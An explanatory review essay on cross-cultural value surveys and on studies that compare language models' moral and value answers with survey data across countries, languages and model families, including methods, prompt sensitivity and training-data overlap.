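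Individual nations' rankings also resembled the overall average, correlating with it at 0.80 or more in 83% of samples. That threshold still allows substantial disagreement. A nation that otherwise matched the average could swap the second and sixth of the ten values, putting achievement second and self-direction sixth, and still correlate with it above 0.80. The evidence is therefore good for a common tendency to rank benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, but weaker for a universal order of the values in between.

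Teachers and students have more education than most people and have spent more time in institutions that teach similar values. Schwartz and Bardi included the 13 broader samples partly to check for this, but some of those samples were also narrow. China's consisted of factory workers in Shanghai, and South Africa's of employed white people in Midrand. Seven of the 13 were European, and three came from populations that mainly speak languages brought by European settlers (Australians, Chileans and white South Africans). The other three were from Israel, China and Japan.

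Schwartz and Bardi partly addressed the imbalance by recalculating the teachers' and students' averages so that eight world regions counted equally. The order of the ten values did not change, so the large number of European nations did not produce the ranking. But weighting regions equally does not make them independent, and the researchers did not correct for shared ancestry or contact. An average across eight regions can also hide one with a different ranking.

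The study attributes the common ranking to what societies need to function, which is compatible with both a shared psychology and societies developing the same values independently. Diffusion remains a serious alternative, particularly for teachers and students, because modern school systems have copied one another. Common descent is also possible, since the study compared averages and did not trace how rankings changed.

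### Problems with national averages

*A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* (Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke, 2020) objects to describing a country by its average values, because averaging people with opposing priorities can produce a profile that matches nobody.

Their own table of ideal rankings illustrates how this happens. Someone who puts conformity first should rank benevolence about third or fourth, universalism fifth or sixth, and self-direction seventh or eighth. Someone who puts stimulation first should rank self-direction second or third, universalism fourth or fifth, and benevolence sixth or seventh. If a country is split evenly between these two types, benevolence, universalism, self-direction and conformity all tie for the best average rank. Schwartz and Bardi found benevolence, universalism and self-direction at the top worldwide, yet nobody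 in this imaginary country puts any of those three first.

The real averages are not this flat, so a mixture of opposites is unlikely to account for the whole ranking. But a shared national average does not show that most individuals share the ranking. Witte and colleagues propose comparing distributions instead. They assign each person to the best-fitting ideal ranking, or to none if the correlation is below 0.5, and then compare how common each ideal ranking is in different countries. Under this method, a universal ranking would be the most common one in nearly every country, which is a clearer claim than similarity between averages.

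In *What Can Cross-cultural Correlations Teach Us About Human Nature?*, Pollet, Tybur and colleagues describe the related error of treating a pattern across groups as a pattern across individuals. For instance, richer American states have tended to support the Democratic Party, while richer individuals have tended to support the Republicans. A correlation between two values across nations therefore does not show that the same people hold both, which a claim about universal relations between values would require.

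### Whether a question means the same everywhere

Comparisons between countries also depend on measurement equivalence, which means that a question measures the same thing in the same way everywhere. Researchers usually describe a respondent's answer to an item as

answer = τ + λ × importance of the value + error

Here λ (lambda), the loading, is how strongly the answer responds to the value the item is meant to measure. The intercept, τ (tau), is the answer that the model expects when the importance is zero. Researchers distinguish three levels of equivalence:

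- Configural equivalence requires the same items to reflect the same values in every country.
- Metric equivalence also requires equal loadings, so that researchers can compare how values relate to one another.
- Scalar equivalence also requires equal intercepts, so that they can compare averages.

Suppose people in two countries value power equally, but one country's translation of the survey item makes power sound like bullying. If this lowers every answer there by one point, power will have a lower average in that country, but its correlations with other values will not change. The survey could therefore measure the circle of values correctly and still get the ranking wrong.

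Schwartz and Bardi support their comparison with analyses of 47 cultures, in which 45 items grouped with the expected values. They conclude that these items have nearly equivalent meanings. Researchers in 18 countries added values they thought the survey had missed, and these fitted into the existing ten categories. This is good evidence that people in many countries recognise the same kinds of values, but the grouping of items is little evidence of whether their intercepts are equal.

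They also adjusted each sample's ratings to the same overall average. This corrects for respondents who rate everything highly, but not for a translation that affects one value. The newer Portrait Values Questionnaire meets the configural and metric standards for almost all of its nineteen values, and the values fall in the predicted order around the circle. The evidence is therefore stronger for universal relations between values than for a universal ranking, which needs comparable averages.

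Even with perfect translations, the ranking would depend on the items chosen to represent each value. The survey represents power partly by wealth, and benevolence partly by honesty. If another questionnaire represented power by the ability to protect one's family, power might rank higher in every country.

### Four decades of diverging values

A ranking that nations once shared may also change. Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analysed the World Values Survey answers of 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. For each of 40 questions, they measured how widely the countries' average answers were spread. The spread grew over time for 27 of the questions, which means that countries became less alike on them.

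The spread between countries grew most on questions about personal freedom and obedience. It rose by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 94% on prostitution, by 61% on euthanasia and by 42% on the importance of obedience in children. Between each country's first and most recent surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality for children fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

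*Why globalization might be pushing cultures farther apart* contrasts this result with a "radiation model" of modernisation, in which modern life affects every culture it reaches in a similar way. The regional pattern does not fit that model. On the seven questions that diverged most, Europe, the Americas and Oceania moved towards greater personal freedom, while the averages for Asia and Africa stayed about the same. Neighbouring countries became more alike while the world as a whole became less alike. Wealth also did not have the same effect everywhere. Income per person grew by similar amounts in Hong Kong and Canada between 2000 and 2020, but acceptance of homosexuality rose faster in Canada. The importance people placed on teaching children to work hard fell in Canada and rose in Hong Kong.

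Changes in which countries took part do not seem to explain the divergence, because it also appeared among 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. In those countries, however, it grew between the 1990s and 2000s and then levelled off. To account for dependence between countries, Jackson and Medvedev grouped them by continent and, in a separate analysis, corrected for the distance between them. The divergence remained in both analyses. Neither corrects for shared ancestry, which may matter because Australia's values have moved with those of Europe and North America, not with those of its Asian neighbours.

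These results count against a universal level of support for personal freedom, but they do not show that any value is absent anywhere. They also make it less likely that global media have recently spread a single set of values on these questions. Neighbouring cultures may still have adopted values from each other, or adapted separately to similar regional conditions.

Countries appear to disagree less about the behaviour that morality-as-cooperation covers than about sex and reproduction. An earlier analysis of World Values Survey data from about 90 countries, which Curry and colleagues summarise, separated questions about cooperation, such as lying, from questions about sex and reproduction, such as homosexuality. Differences between countries accounted for about 9% of the variation in answers about cooperation and 22% in answers about sex and reproduction. A survey with many questions about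 honesty could therefore make the same countries look much more alike than a survey with many questions about sex.

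## Measuring a language model's values against surveys

The choice of questions matters just as much when a language model answers the survey, because a model that condemns theft and bribery will look close to nearly every country on those subjects. How researchers word the prompt, score the replies and measure closeness can each change the result too.

### From a survey question to a distance

A test of universal values needs some questions that people agree on and some that they don't. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025) calculated how much average answers to 19 moral questions in the World Values Survey vary across 55 countries. Converted to the survey's ten-point scale, the standard deviation between countries (roughly, how far a typical country is from the overall average) is about half a point for whether stealing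 is justifiable and 2.1 points for sex before marriage. These figures are approximate because the team counted missing answers as zeros on a scale that starts at one.

The next decision is how to word the prompt. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) used three kinds of prompt. One asked how "a population of adults" would answer without naming a country, another named a country, and the third named a country and a year. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) instead told each model that it was a human being, with variations such as "average", "typical" or a world citizen, and asked for one answer. Neither the country-free prompt nor the human-being prompt gives a pure default answer, because the first asks for an estimate about other people and the second assigns a role. A prompt containing only the question and an instruction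 to answer it without adding anything comes closer.

The researcher then needs a distribution, the share of answers that falls on each option. The researcher can estimate it from repeated replies or from the model's probabilities for each reply. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) scored 20 models both from such probabilities and from direct ratings. Daryani and her colleagues instead asked the model to state the whole distribution, repeating every question ten times and averaging the results. They point out that variation among one model's replies need not match variation among people, and they cite earlier research in which stated distributions came closest to human ones.

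To put a distribution on the survey's scale, they multiplied each option by its probability and added up the products, which gives an average answer. They then standardised it:

score = (average answer − survey average) / survey standard deviation

For example, the four models' answers on whether homosexuality is justifiable averaged 4.32. The survey average was 3.58 and the standard deviation among respondents was 3.21, so the score is (4.32 − 3.58) / 3.21, or 0.23 in the accepting direction. After reversing items such as the importance of God, so that high scores always meant secular or self-expression values, the team averaged the scores for each axis of the Inglehart–Welzel map. The survey data went through the same steps. The distance from a model to a country is then the length of a straight line on the map:

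distance = √((*x*_model − *x*_country)² + (*y*_model − *y*_country)²)

On this version of the map, countries lie within about 0.7 units of the centre on each axis, and their average distance from the centre is 0.40 units. Nguyen and Ahmad used the coordinates of the published map, which cover a much wider range, so distances in the two studies are not comparable.

### Three predictions for country-free answers

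If models have learned values that all people share, the answers they give when no country is specified should be equally close to every region's on questions where people agree. If they have a Western default, their answers should be closest to those of English-speaking countries. Münker (2025) asks in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* whether AI systems represent human values or merely average them. If they average across cultures, their answers should fall near the centre of the map.

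| Hypothesis | Questions on which people agree | Questions on which people disagree | Place on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared values | Equally close to every region, and within the range of human answers | No prediction | No prediction |
| Western default | Close to every region, because the West agrees with the rest | Closest to English-speaking countries | Among English-speaking countries |
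| Averaging | Close to every region | Near the world average | Near the centre |

The first column is nearly the same for all three hypotheses. A wrong answer to a question on which countries agree would count against shared values, but a right answer would not favour shared values over the other two hypotheses. The model's answers must also fall within the human range, because equal closeness to every country is too easy to achieve by itself. Countries barely differ on stealing, so a model that called stealing almost always justifiable would be about equally far from all of them.

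Different hypotheses can be true of different questions. A model's answers might match everyone's view of theft but match American opinion on divorce. Averaging can also give the same result as a Western default, because an average of mostly English text could be close to the United States on the map, whereas an average of the world's people would be near the centre.

### Where country-free answers fall on the map

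Two earlier studies made it the standard view that language models default to Western values. According to Nguyen and Ahmad's review, Atari and colleagues found in 2023 that models' answers to psychological tests were outliers compared with those of people worldwide, and were most similar to those of people in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) societies. In 2024, Tao and colleagues put ten survey questions to five GPT models and placed the answers on a cultural map of 107 countries. The models were close to the English-speaking and Protestant European countries, and Tao and colleagues attributed this to the training text.

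Nguyen and Ahmad repeated this test with twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers, and 88 countries. Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, including four Chinese models, were all in the self-expression half. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) similarly found that ten Chinese and ten American models all answered two value surveys more like Americans than like Chinese people.

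These results are evidence against the idea that language models give the average human answer. In Nguyen and Ahmad's test, GPT-4o and three other models always chose 10, the most accepting answer, when asked whether homosexuality is justifiable. The prompts cast the models as ordinary human beings, but the average human answer in Daryani's survey data was 3.58.

The ten models agreed only on the self-expression axis, and even there GPT-4o-mini scored 6.05 while GPT-4o, from the same family, scored 3.66. On the axis from traditional to secular values, the models ranged from −1.72 for GPT-4o-mini to 3.96 for one of the small Qwen models. "Western" therefore describes their positions only loosely. Nguyen and Ahmad also asked every question in English, and they leave open whether a Chinese model would answer differently in Chinese.

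Daryani and colleagues tested four more recent models on 40 countries, and their results are harder to fit to any of the three hypotheses.

| Model | Average distance to countries, none named | Average distance when the prompt named the country | Countries whose named answers were closest to the country-free answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.49 | 0.18 | Argentina, Uruguay |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.53 | 0.15 | Uruguay, United States |
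| GPT-5.5 | 0.55 | 0.19 | Argentina, Uruguay |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.62 | 0.24 | Taiwan, Singapore |

A model at the centre of the map would be about 0.40 units from the countries on average, so none of the four models was there. We can roughly estimate how far away they were, because the average squared distance from any point to the countries equals the countries' average squared distance from their centre (about 0.22 here) plus the squared distance from the point to that centre. Claude was therefore at least 0.15 units from the centre and Qwen at least 0.40, which is as far out as the average country.

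The models did not group with the English-speaking countries either. The United States was one of the five closest countries for every model except Claude, but Argentina and Uruguay were among the five closest for all four. Australia, Canada and New Zealand were in the sample but were not among the five closest for any model. These rankings compare a model's country-free answers with its own estimates for each country, not with the survey results. The estimates for Taiwan, for instance, were among the least accurate, so Qwen's answers may have been further from Taiwan's survey results than they appear.

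Daryani's country-free prompt was about an unspecified population, so the answers may reflect how a model represents a typical society rather than the model's default values. The evidence for a Western default is stronger with prompts that required a single answer. The two studies used different models, so it is not clear how much of the difference comes from the prompt.

### One model in the languages of many countries

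Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, used the plainest of the prompts that don't name a country. They gave gpt-4o-mini 13 survey questions about whether various acts are justifiable, in the languages that interviewers had used in each country, and told it to answer without comment. They asked every question ten times per language. For countries with several languages, they weighted the answers by each language's share of the questionnaires, so German answers made up 70% of Switzerland's score, French 25% and Italian 5%.

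The answers changed with the language, but languages that produced similar answers did not clearly belong to the same families. *Clash of Languages* (2026) likewise found that differences between prompt languages barely match the usual groupings of civilisations. The model's answers were closest to the local population's in English-speaking and Western European countries.

The pattern depended heavily on the topic. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, the model's answers varied much less than people's and clustered in the range typical of WEIRD countries, as we would expect if the model defaulted to Western values. Vicario and colleagues also describe these answers as more restrictive than public opinion outside the West, which seems to be a mistake, because WEIRD countries are more accepting on these topics than other countries are.

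The model almost completely condemned bribery, tax fraud, fare-dodging and false benefit claims in every language. Most populations are less strict, so the model exaggerated a tendency that people share, and its answers were further from those of the more permissive countries than from those of the stricter ones. Someone who saw only the model's answers might mistake its near-complete condemnation for a universal value.

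Political violence is a better test of shared values, because people in nearly every surveyed country reject it. The model's answers about it varied more than people's and, in many languages, moved towards the middle of the scale. The prediction for questions people agree on therefore failed in one of the clearest cases. Vicario and colleagues suggest that the answers depend on how severe an act the phrase implies. If so, the failure may reflect the phrase's ambiguity more than the model's values.

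The design also uses one set of Spanish answers for Argentina, Chile and Mexico, so those countries cannot differ in the model's version of the map even if their populations do. The model tested, gpt-4o-mini, is a small model from the GPT-4 generation, and a current model might behave differently.

### Estimates for named countries

Prompts that name a country instead test whether a model captures how people differ between countries. Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues found that models showed less disagreement across cultures on moral topics than surveys do. They compared the probabilities a model gave to paired sentences, such as "In the United States abortion is always justifiable" and the same sentence with "never" in place of "always". They did this for every country and topic, using five pairs of opposite judgements and two sentence patterns. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average variance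 between countries was 0.075 in the World Values Survey but only 0.004 to 0.021 in the models. One model, BLOOM, showed almost no variation on homosexuality, one of the topics on which countries differ most.

This is weak evidence that models have learned a consensus. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and some belonged to the GPT-2 family. Naming a different country may hardly change the output of a model that small, which would then give every country the same score whatever the topic. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models that can follow instructions match the surveys much better, particularly for WEIRD countries. Daryani's team checked its four recent models on both axes of the map and found that they placed countries too close together in only three of the eight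 cases.

*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* is a larger study by Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. It compared GPT models' estimates of the moral concerns of the average person in 48 countries with survey answers. The survey measured concern for care, equality, proportionality (rewards according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports that the study covered 90,802 people and 103,680 model answers.

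The models tended to overestimate overall moral concern in Western countries such as the United States and Australia, and to underestimate it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The largest errors were for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models also underestimated concern for purity in most countries, so a researcher who trusted their estimates might wrongly drop purity from a list of possible universals. Zewail and her co-authors repeated the test in local languages with 4,666 new participants from nine countries, and the models still underestimated moral concern in non-Western populations.

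Another check used the seven values of morality-as-cooperation, with data from 63 countries in 29 languages. This check matters more for universality because these values are among the most likely to be present everywhere. The models' errors were again large for non-Western populations, though they should have been small in every region if the models had learned that people everywhere care about family, reciprocity and the other values. However, the result concerns how strongly people hold the values, so it does not show that the models treated any of them as absent. The main survey also took place online, and its respondents may have been more educated and better connected than other people in their countries.

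### Cultural distance from the United States

If models are tuned to American culture, their accuracy should fall steadily as countries become less like the United States. Testing this requires a measure of cultural distance. One option is the cultural fixation index, which Muthukrishna and colleagues adapted from genetics in 2020. It gives the share of the variation in survey answers that lies between two countries, as opposed to within them:

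index = (*H*_total − *H*_within) / *H*_total

Here *H* is the chance that two people picked at random give different answers. Suppose 80% of people in the United States and 40% in another country answer yes to a question. The chance that two people differ is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 within the United States and 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 within the other country, so the average, *H*_within, is 0.40. If the two populations are pooled equally, 60% say yes and *H*_total is 0.48. The index is (0.48 − 0.40) / 0.48, or about 0.17. A full comparison averages over many questions.

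In *Cultural Authenticity*, MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026) applied the index to nine countries. They sorted people's accounts of what mattered most in their own culture into topics such as cuisine, customs and architecture, then compared the mix of topics with the mix in descriptions by three models. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the match got worse as cultural distance from the United States increased. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no significant trend.

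Nine countries are very few for estimating a trend, and they are not independent. France, Italy and Germany share a good deal of history, as do Japan and South Korea, so the trend may reflect a contrast between two or three groups of related countries. The study also measured which topics people and models mention, and values were only one of many. A model could write too much about Japanese food and still describe Japanese values correctly.

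The three models made almost the same errors, with correlations of about 0.97. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues attribute this to a bias built into how developers train such models. Part of the similarity may have a simpler cause. About 45% of people's answers fell under architecture and physical spaces, while the models wrote long descriptions that covered most topics fairly evenly. Any three systems that covered topics evenly would underrepresent that category and so make similar errors.

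In Daryani's results, accuracy did not simply decline with distance from the United States. When the prompt named the country, the four models' average error was smallest for Iran (0.09 units) and largest for Thailand (0.40). Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five least accurately placed countries, although plenty of online text exists in their languages. Qwen, GPT and Claude placed countries too far towards self-expression on average, but Gemini did not.

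These models may have done better than the ones in Zewail's study because they are newer, or because their training data included the survey's published results. Their estimates also tended to be out of date. On average, they most resembled survey results from 4.5 to 7 years before the latest ones, and adding the year to the prompt made almost no difference. *The Culture Within* (2026) compares the survey with models' internal representations of countries. Like estimates for named countries, these representations do not show a model's default values.

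### When the wording matters more than the model

All these comparisons assume that a model would give about the same answer if someone slightly reworded the question, but often it would not. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that changing the labels of two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral judgement.

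Nguyen and Ahmad measured the problem for their twelve models and ten questions. They asked each question ten times in the same words, then in 30 versions that combined ten descriptions of the respondent with three tones: neutral, friendly and combative. From the results they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each pair of model and question:

ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

σ_seed is the standard deviation of the answers when only chance varies, and σ_prompt is the standard deviation when the wording varies. σ_culture is the standard deviation between the average answers of the different models. A ratio above 1 means that noise is larger than the typical difference between models.

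After excluding refusals, 117 pairs were usable, and the ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of them (42%). It exceeded 2 in 14 pairs and reached 5.56 for one model's answers on abortion. Bigger models were not consistently more stable. GPT-4o failed on six of the ten questions, while GPT-4o-mini failed on two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on only one, but its answer on homosexuality changed from the original in 25 of 29 rewordings.

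Changing only the prompt's tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, which is comparable to the distance between some countries. This was the largest shift, and one of the Qwen models moved by only 0.11. On average, both friendly and combative prompts pushed models towards secular and self-expression values. A study that used only one tone could therefore exaggerate or understate a Western default.

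σ_culture measures how much models differ from one another, not how much countries do, so its name is misleading. If every model had learned the same values, σ_culture would be small and the ratio of noise to σ_culture would be high, even if rewording changed the answers very little. To find out which country a model resembles, it is better to divide the noise by the standard deviation between countries. With a noise of one point and a spread of 0.8 points between models, a question about sex before marriage would have a ratio of 1.25 and fail Nguyen and Ahmad's test. If the noise were divided by the 2.1 points between countries instead, the ratio would be 0.48.

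Countries differ by only about half a point on stealing, so one point of noise would be almost twice as large as the differences between them. The questions that matter most for shared values therefore need the most precise measurement. Models may well be steadier on these questions, since a model that always answers "never justifiable" has no noise, but the researcher has to check this.

### How much repetition a test needs

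Suppose a researcher uses *W* wordings and asks each one *R* times. If the wordings are independent, the standard error of the average answer is

√(σ_prompt² / *W* + σ_seed² / (*W* × *R*))

If the standard deviation is one point between wordings and one point between repeats of the same wording, asking a single wording 300 times leaves an error of 1.0 points, because repetition does not average out the effect of that wording. Asking 30 wordings ten times each takes the same number of queries and reduces the error to 0.19 points. Daryani and her colleagues repeated each question ten times but used a single set of instructions, relying on earlier research in which stated distributions changed little with the wording.

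Rewordings are not independent either, for much the same reason that related cultures are not. Ten prompts in a friendly tone share whatever effect friendliness has. If prompts in the same tone have a correlation of 0.5, 30 wordings split evenly among three tones are equivalent to 30 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about five, independent wordings, by the same formula used for the effective number of cultures. Splitting them among ten tones, with three wordings each, raises that number to 15.

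Researchers can vary the tone, the instructions around the survey question, and the order and labels of the options, but they should keep the question's wording, since changing it may change what it measures. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" to get around one model's refusals. When they went back to the survey's wording, "How important is God", the median noise-to-signal ratio for that question fell from 1.45 to 0.95.

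Refusals should be counted separately from answers. Llama 3.1-8B refused to answer on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic speakers, refused to answer on national pride. Treating refusals as neutral answers would make the models look moderate and perfectly consistent, while leaving out the questions would shift the comparison towards topics on which countries differ less.

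Nguyen and Ahmad recommend choosing the prompt in advance, reporting the results of at least one alternative, giving a margin of error for every position on the map, and dropping questions with a ratio above 1. The last rule would have removed a median of four questions out of ten. That rule is also risky in a test of universality because the ratio rises when models agree, so it could discard the questions on which they agree most. It would be better to keep those questions and report wider margins.

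A reasonable minimum would be 30 wordings of each question, in as many tones as possible, with each wording asked ten times in every language tested. For 13 questions in 20 languages, that comes to 78,000 replies per model, fewer than Zewail and her co-authors collected.

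## Shared training data and shared model origins

Asking one model a question in thirty wordings and twenty languages would measure its answers precisely, but the twenty sets of answers would not be evidence from twenty cultures, because they would all come from the same model.

The way developers build models makes it unlikely that a model learns Swahili values from Swahili writers and keeps them separate from what it learns in English. If it did, its answers could still carry separate information.

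### How one culture's values reach other languages

Most of the training text is in English (Benkler and colleagues give 93% for OpenAI), so it contains far more arguments about divorce in English than in Swahili.

Some of the text in other languages is translated. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024) examined 6.38 billion sentences from sets of translations on the web, and about 57% of them belonged to sets covering three or more languages. For the ten languages with the least data, the average set covered 8.6 languages, compared with 4.0 for the ten with the most. The sample contained only sentences that had a translation, so these figures don't measure how much of the whole web is translated. But they suggest that translated text in a language with little data is especially likely to exist in many other languages too. If a page of advice on raising polite children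 is translated from English into Swahili, Yoruba and six other languages, and a model is trained on all nine versions, its training data contains one author's opinion nine times, which is the same objection Galton made to Tylor's table.

For many small languages, scripture is one of the few long texts available. *Massively Multilingual Text Translation For Low-Resource Languages* (2024) calls the Bible the most translated text. In 2018 it was available in 2,530 languages, while Wikipedia covered 282, according to *Lessons from the Bible on Modern Topics* (2018). *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Tangkhul–English* (2026) describes one collection of Bible translations in over 1,000 languages and another of Jehovah's Witnesses publications in over 300. The paper's own training data for Tangkhul, a language of north-east India, came mainly from a Bible.

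Researchers use these collections to build translation systems, and the developers of large chatbots may use them differently or not at all. Still, no model can learn from Tangkhul newspapers that aren't online. If a model gives the same moral answer in 300 small languages, the source might be one church's magazines. Missionaries had already made Tonga and Tuvalu less independent of each other, and training text full of scripture would make a model's answers in their languages even more alike. Such answers would be partly right about the people, many of whom are Christians, but would miss whatever they value that the Bible does not discuss.

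Values can also transfer between languages inside the model. A model has limited capacity, so during training it tends to reuse the same internal patterns for an idea in different languages. This is why training on a task in English often improves performance on that task in other languages. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (Aksoy, 2024) describes this transfer as a benefit for languages with little text. The same process could lead a model to express attitudes to divorce in Swahili that it learned from English text.

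Rakshit, Goldberg and Conklin (2026), in *Similarity All The Way Up*, studied how models arrange languages internally. They ran 7,500 sentences in each of 38 Indo-European languages through twelve models and measured how much the activations for each pair of languages overlapped. They then built family trees by joining the most similar languages first. The trees broadly matched one that linguists had derived from shared vocabulary. Hindi and Urdu were in the same branch, although they use different scripts. The trees also contained odd mistakes, such as Greek being paired with Welsh in several models.

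For eight of the models, Rakshit and colleagues compared the quality of the tree with how well the model transferred between languages on a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models with better trees tended to transfer better, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.79 for two measures of the tree's overall fit. A stricter measure, which requires exact matches within each branch, showed no clear relationship with transfer. Eight models is a small sample, and more multilingual training text could explain both the better trees and the better scores.

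If values transfer more readily between related languages, a model's German and Dutch answers are closer to being duplicates than its German and Bengali answers. A researcher could then reuse the linguistic proximity matrix for prompt languages. It is uncertain whether values transfer this way, since the answers in Vicario and colleagues' study did not clearly follow language families.

Fine-tuning comes last and applies to every language at once. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) point out in *Multilingual != Multicultural* that developers often use mostly English examples and American raters for it. The paper uses Danish and Dutch as test cases because each is spoken mainly in one country. A model's answers in Danish should resemble those of Danes if its values come from its pretraining text, and those of Americans if they come from fine-tuning in English.

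Researchers asked models in each language to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic, then compared the share in favour with the share in the World Values Survey. Google's Gemma models tended to match speakers' values more closely in the languages they handled better. OpenAI's models showed this pattern only in English. The models' answers also varied much more from one prompt to the next than resampled human answers did. Fluency in a language is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned its speakers' values, but the experiment does not show how much of the mismatch comes from fine-tuning.

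### One Model, Many Morals

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of moral reasoning across languages. The researchers tested 13 open-weight models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Two of their four sets of moral questions were originally in English and one in Chinese, and they translated these into the other languages. The fourth, UniMoral, contains dilemmas and human verdicts collected separately in each language.

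The models' verdicts changed with the language of the question. On the questions from English sources, a model's English and Spanish verdicts differed in 18% of cases on average, and its English and Chinese verdicts in 21%. The models also agreed best with human verdicts in English, even on UniMoral, where speakers of each language had supplied their own verdicts. Their F1 scores there, which measure accuracy from 0 to 1, were 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. On the Chinese questions, the models scored highest in Russian, at 0.51, rather than in Chinese.

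Some of this variation probably has little to do with values. On questions about justice, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scored about 0.8 in Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish but 0.13 in Hindi, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The 27-billion-parameter version scored 0.93 in Hindi. It seems more likely that the smaller model failed to produce usable Hindi answers than that it encoded the opposite view of justice.

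The reasoning behind the verdicts varied less. Farid and colleagues had a Llama model score the larger Qwen model's explanations on ten ethical frameworks. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effect on overall welfare, had the largest share in every language except Hindi, ranging from 0.38 to 0.56. In Hindi, deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules, came first with 0.38. Appeals to divine command were rare in every language. An expert who scored 40 of the English and Hindi explanations mostly agreed with the Llama model's scores.

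This finding is weaker than it sounds because it rests on a single model's explanations, and because the prompts for several sets of questions named the theory to use. One Hindi prompt told the model that it was an expert in utilitarian ethics. The researchers used equivalent prompts in all six languages, so some of the similarity across languages came from the prompts. The list of frameworks also has no entry for Confucian or Hindu ethics, so reasoning from either had to count as another framework.

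To find out whether models copy their moral reasoning from their training data, Farid and colleagues searched the public data used to train OLMo-2-32B, a mostly English model, for exact matches to phrases in its answers. They checked 26,382 English answers and about 7,000 in the other languages. Only about 3% of the words in the English answers matched, and the rate was similarly low in the other languages. Most matches were in the intermediate reasoning, and correct answers contained no more of them than incorrect ones.

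### Shared abstractions or one dominant source

Farid and colleagues conclude that models form abstract moral patterns from varied sources and do not simply reproduce passages. They do not claim that these patterns are universal among people, and they describe the utilitarian tendency as Western. But someone who believes that models encode universal values could use the same results to argue that if sources in six languages lead to the same reasoning, the sources may have something human in common.

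The tracing cannot support that argument. Exact matching finds only documents that contain the model's own words, so most pages matched to Chinese answers should be in Chinese, as 89% were. If the model learned an argument in English and expressed it in Chinese, the search would miss the English source. The model is also unlikely to have learned morals from the matched pages. Those most often matched to Chinese answers include an essay-writing service and articles about the video-game industry. Farid and colleagues warn that a match does not show influence. They also capped the density of matches at 0.05, which may have helped keep the 3% figure low.

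OLMo-2, which was trained mostly on English, scored 0.98 in English, 0.96 in Spanish and 0.94 in Chinese on everyday moral questions from an English source. The larger Qwen model, which was trained on many languages including Chinese, scored only 0.78 in Chinese. So a mostly English model can give the same moral verdicts in Chinese as in English without learning them from much Chinese text. But OLMo-2 scored only 0.22 in Arabic and 0.13 in Hindi, so it can't do this in every language.

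One dominant source could therefore be enough to explain much of the agreement between languages. Shared values could also explain it, because the questions were about whether an act was clearly wrong, and Chinese writers may well agree with English ones about most of those acts. On UniMoral, people's concern for care did not significantly predict the models' choices in any of the six languages. This is only weak evidence against shared human values, because with 194 dilemmas per language, the analysis could easily have missed a modest effect.

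### Family trees of models

Language models, like cultures, are often related, so testing more of them may not provide independent evidence. Developers often start from an existing base model, as the makers of Zephyr and OpenChat did with Mistral 7B. They may also use distillation, training a model to imitate a stronger one, as Google did for its smaller Gemma models. Even developers who train a model from scratch tend to use the same archives of web pages.

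Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, reconstructed these relationships with a method from population genetics. Geneticists compare how common each variant of a gene is in two populations. Yax and colleagues treated each model as a population, the beginning of a text as a gene, and the possible continuations as its variants. If *P*_A and *P*_B are the probabilities that models A and B give to a continuation, their similarity is

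*S* = Σ *P*_A*P*_B / √(Σ *P*_A² × Σ *P*_B²)

where the sums run over every text and every continuation. Suppose there is one text, "I". Model A continues it with "like" 80% of the time and "prefer" 20%, while model B uses "like" 40% of the time and "prefer" 60%. The similarity is (0.32 + 0.12) / √(0.68 × 0.52), or 0.74. The genetic distance is −ln *S*, here 0.30, and a standard algorithm turns the distances between all pairs into a tree.

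The full procedure used 128 texts, sampled 32 times each. Yax and colleagues first tried it on five descendants of Mistral 7B whose ancestry the developers had disclosed. It recovered the true tree exactly from texts about mathematics. With computer code, it got the branches right but put the root in the wrong place.

They then applied it to 111 open models and 45 closed ones, and most fell into their known families. The exceptions included OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models, which come from different organisations but were mixed together in the tree. All three were trained on versions of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Shared training text can therefore make models look related even when none descends from another.

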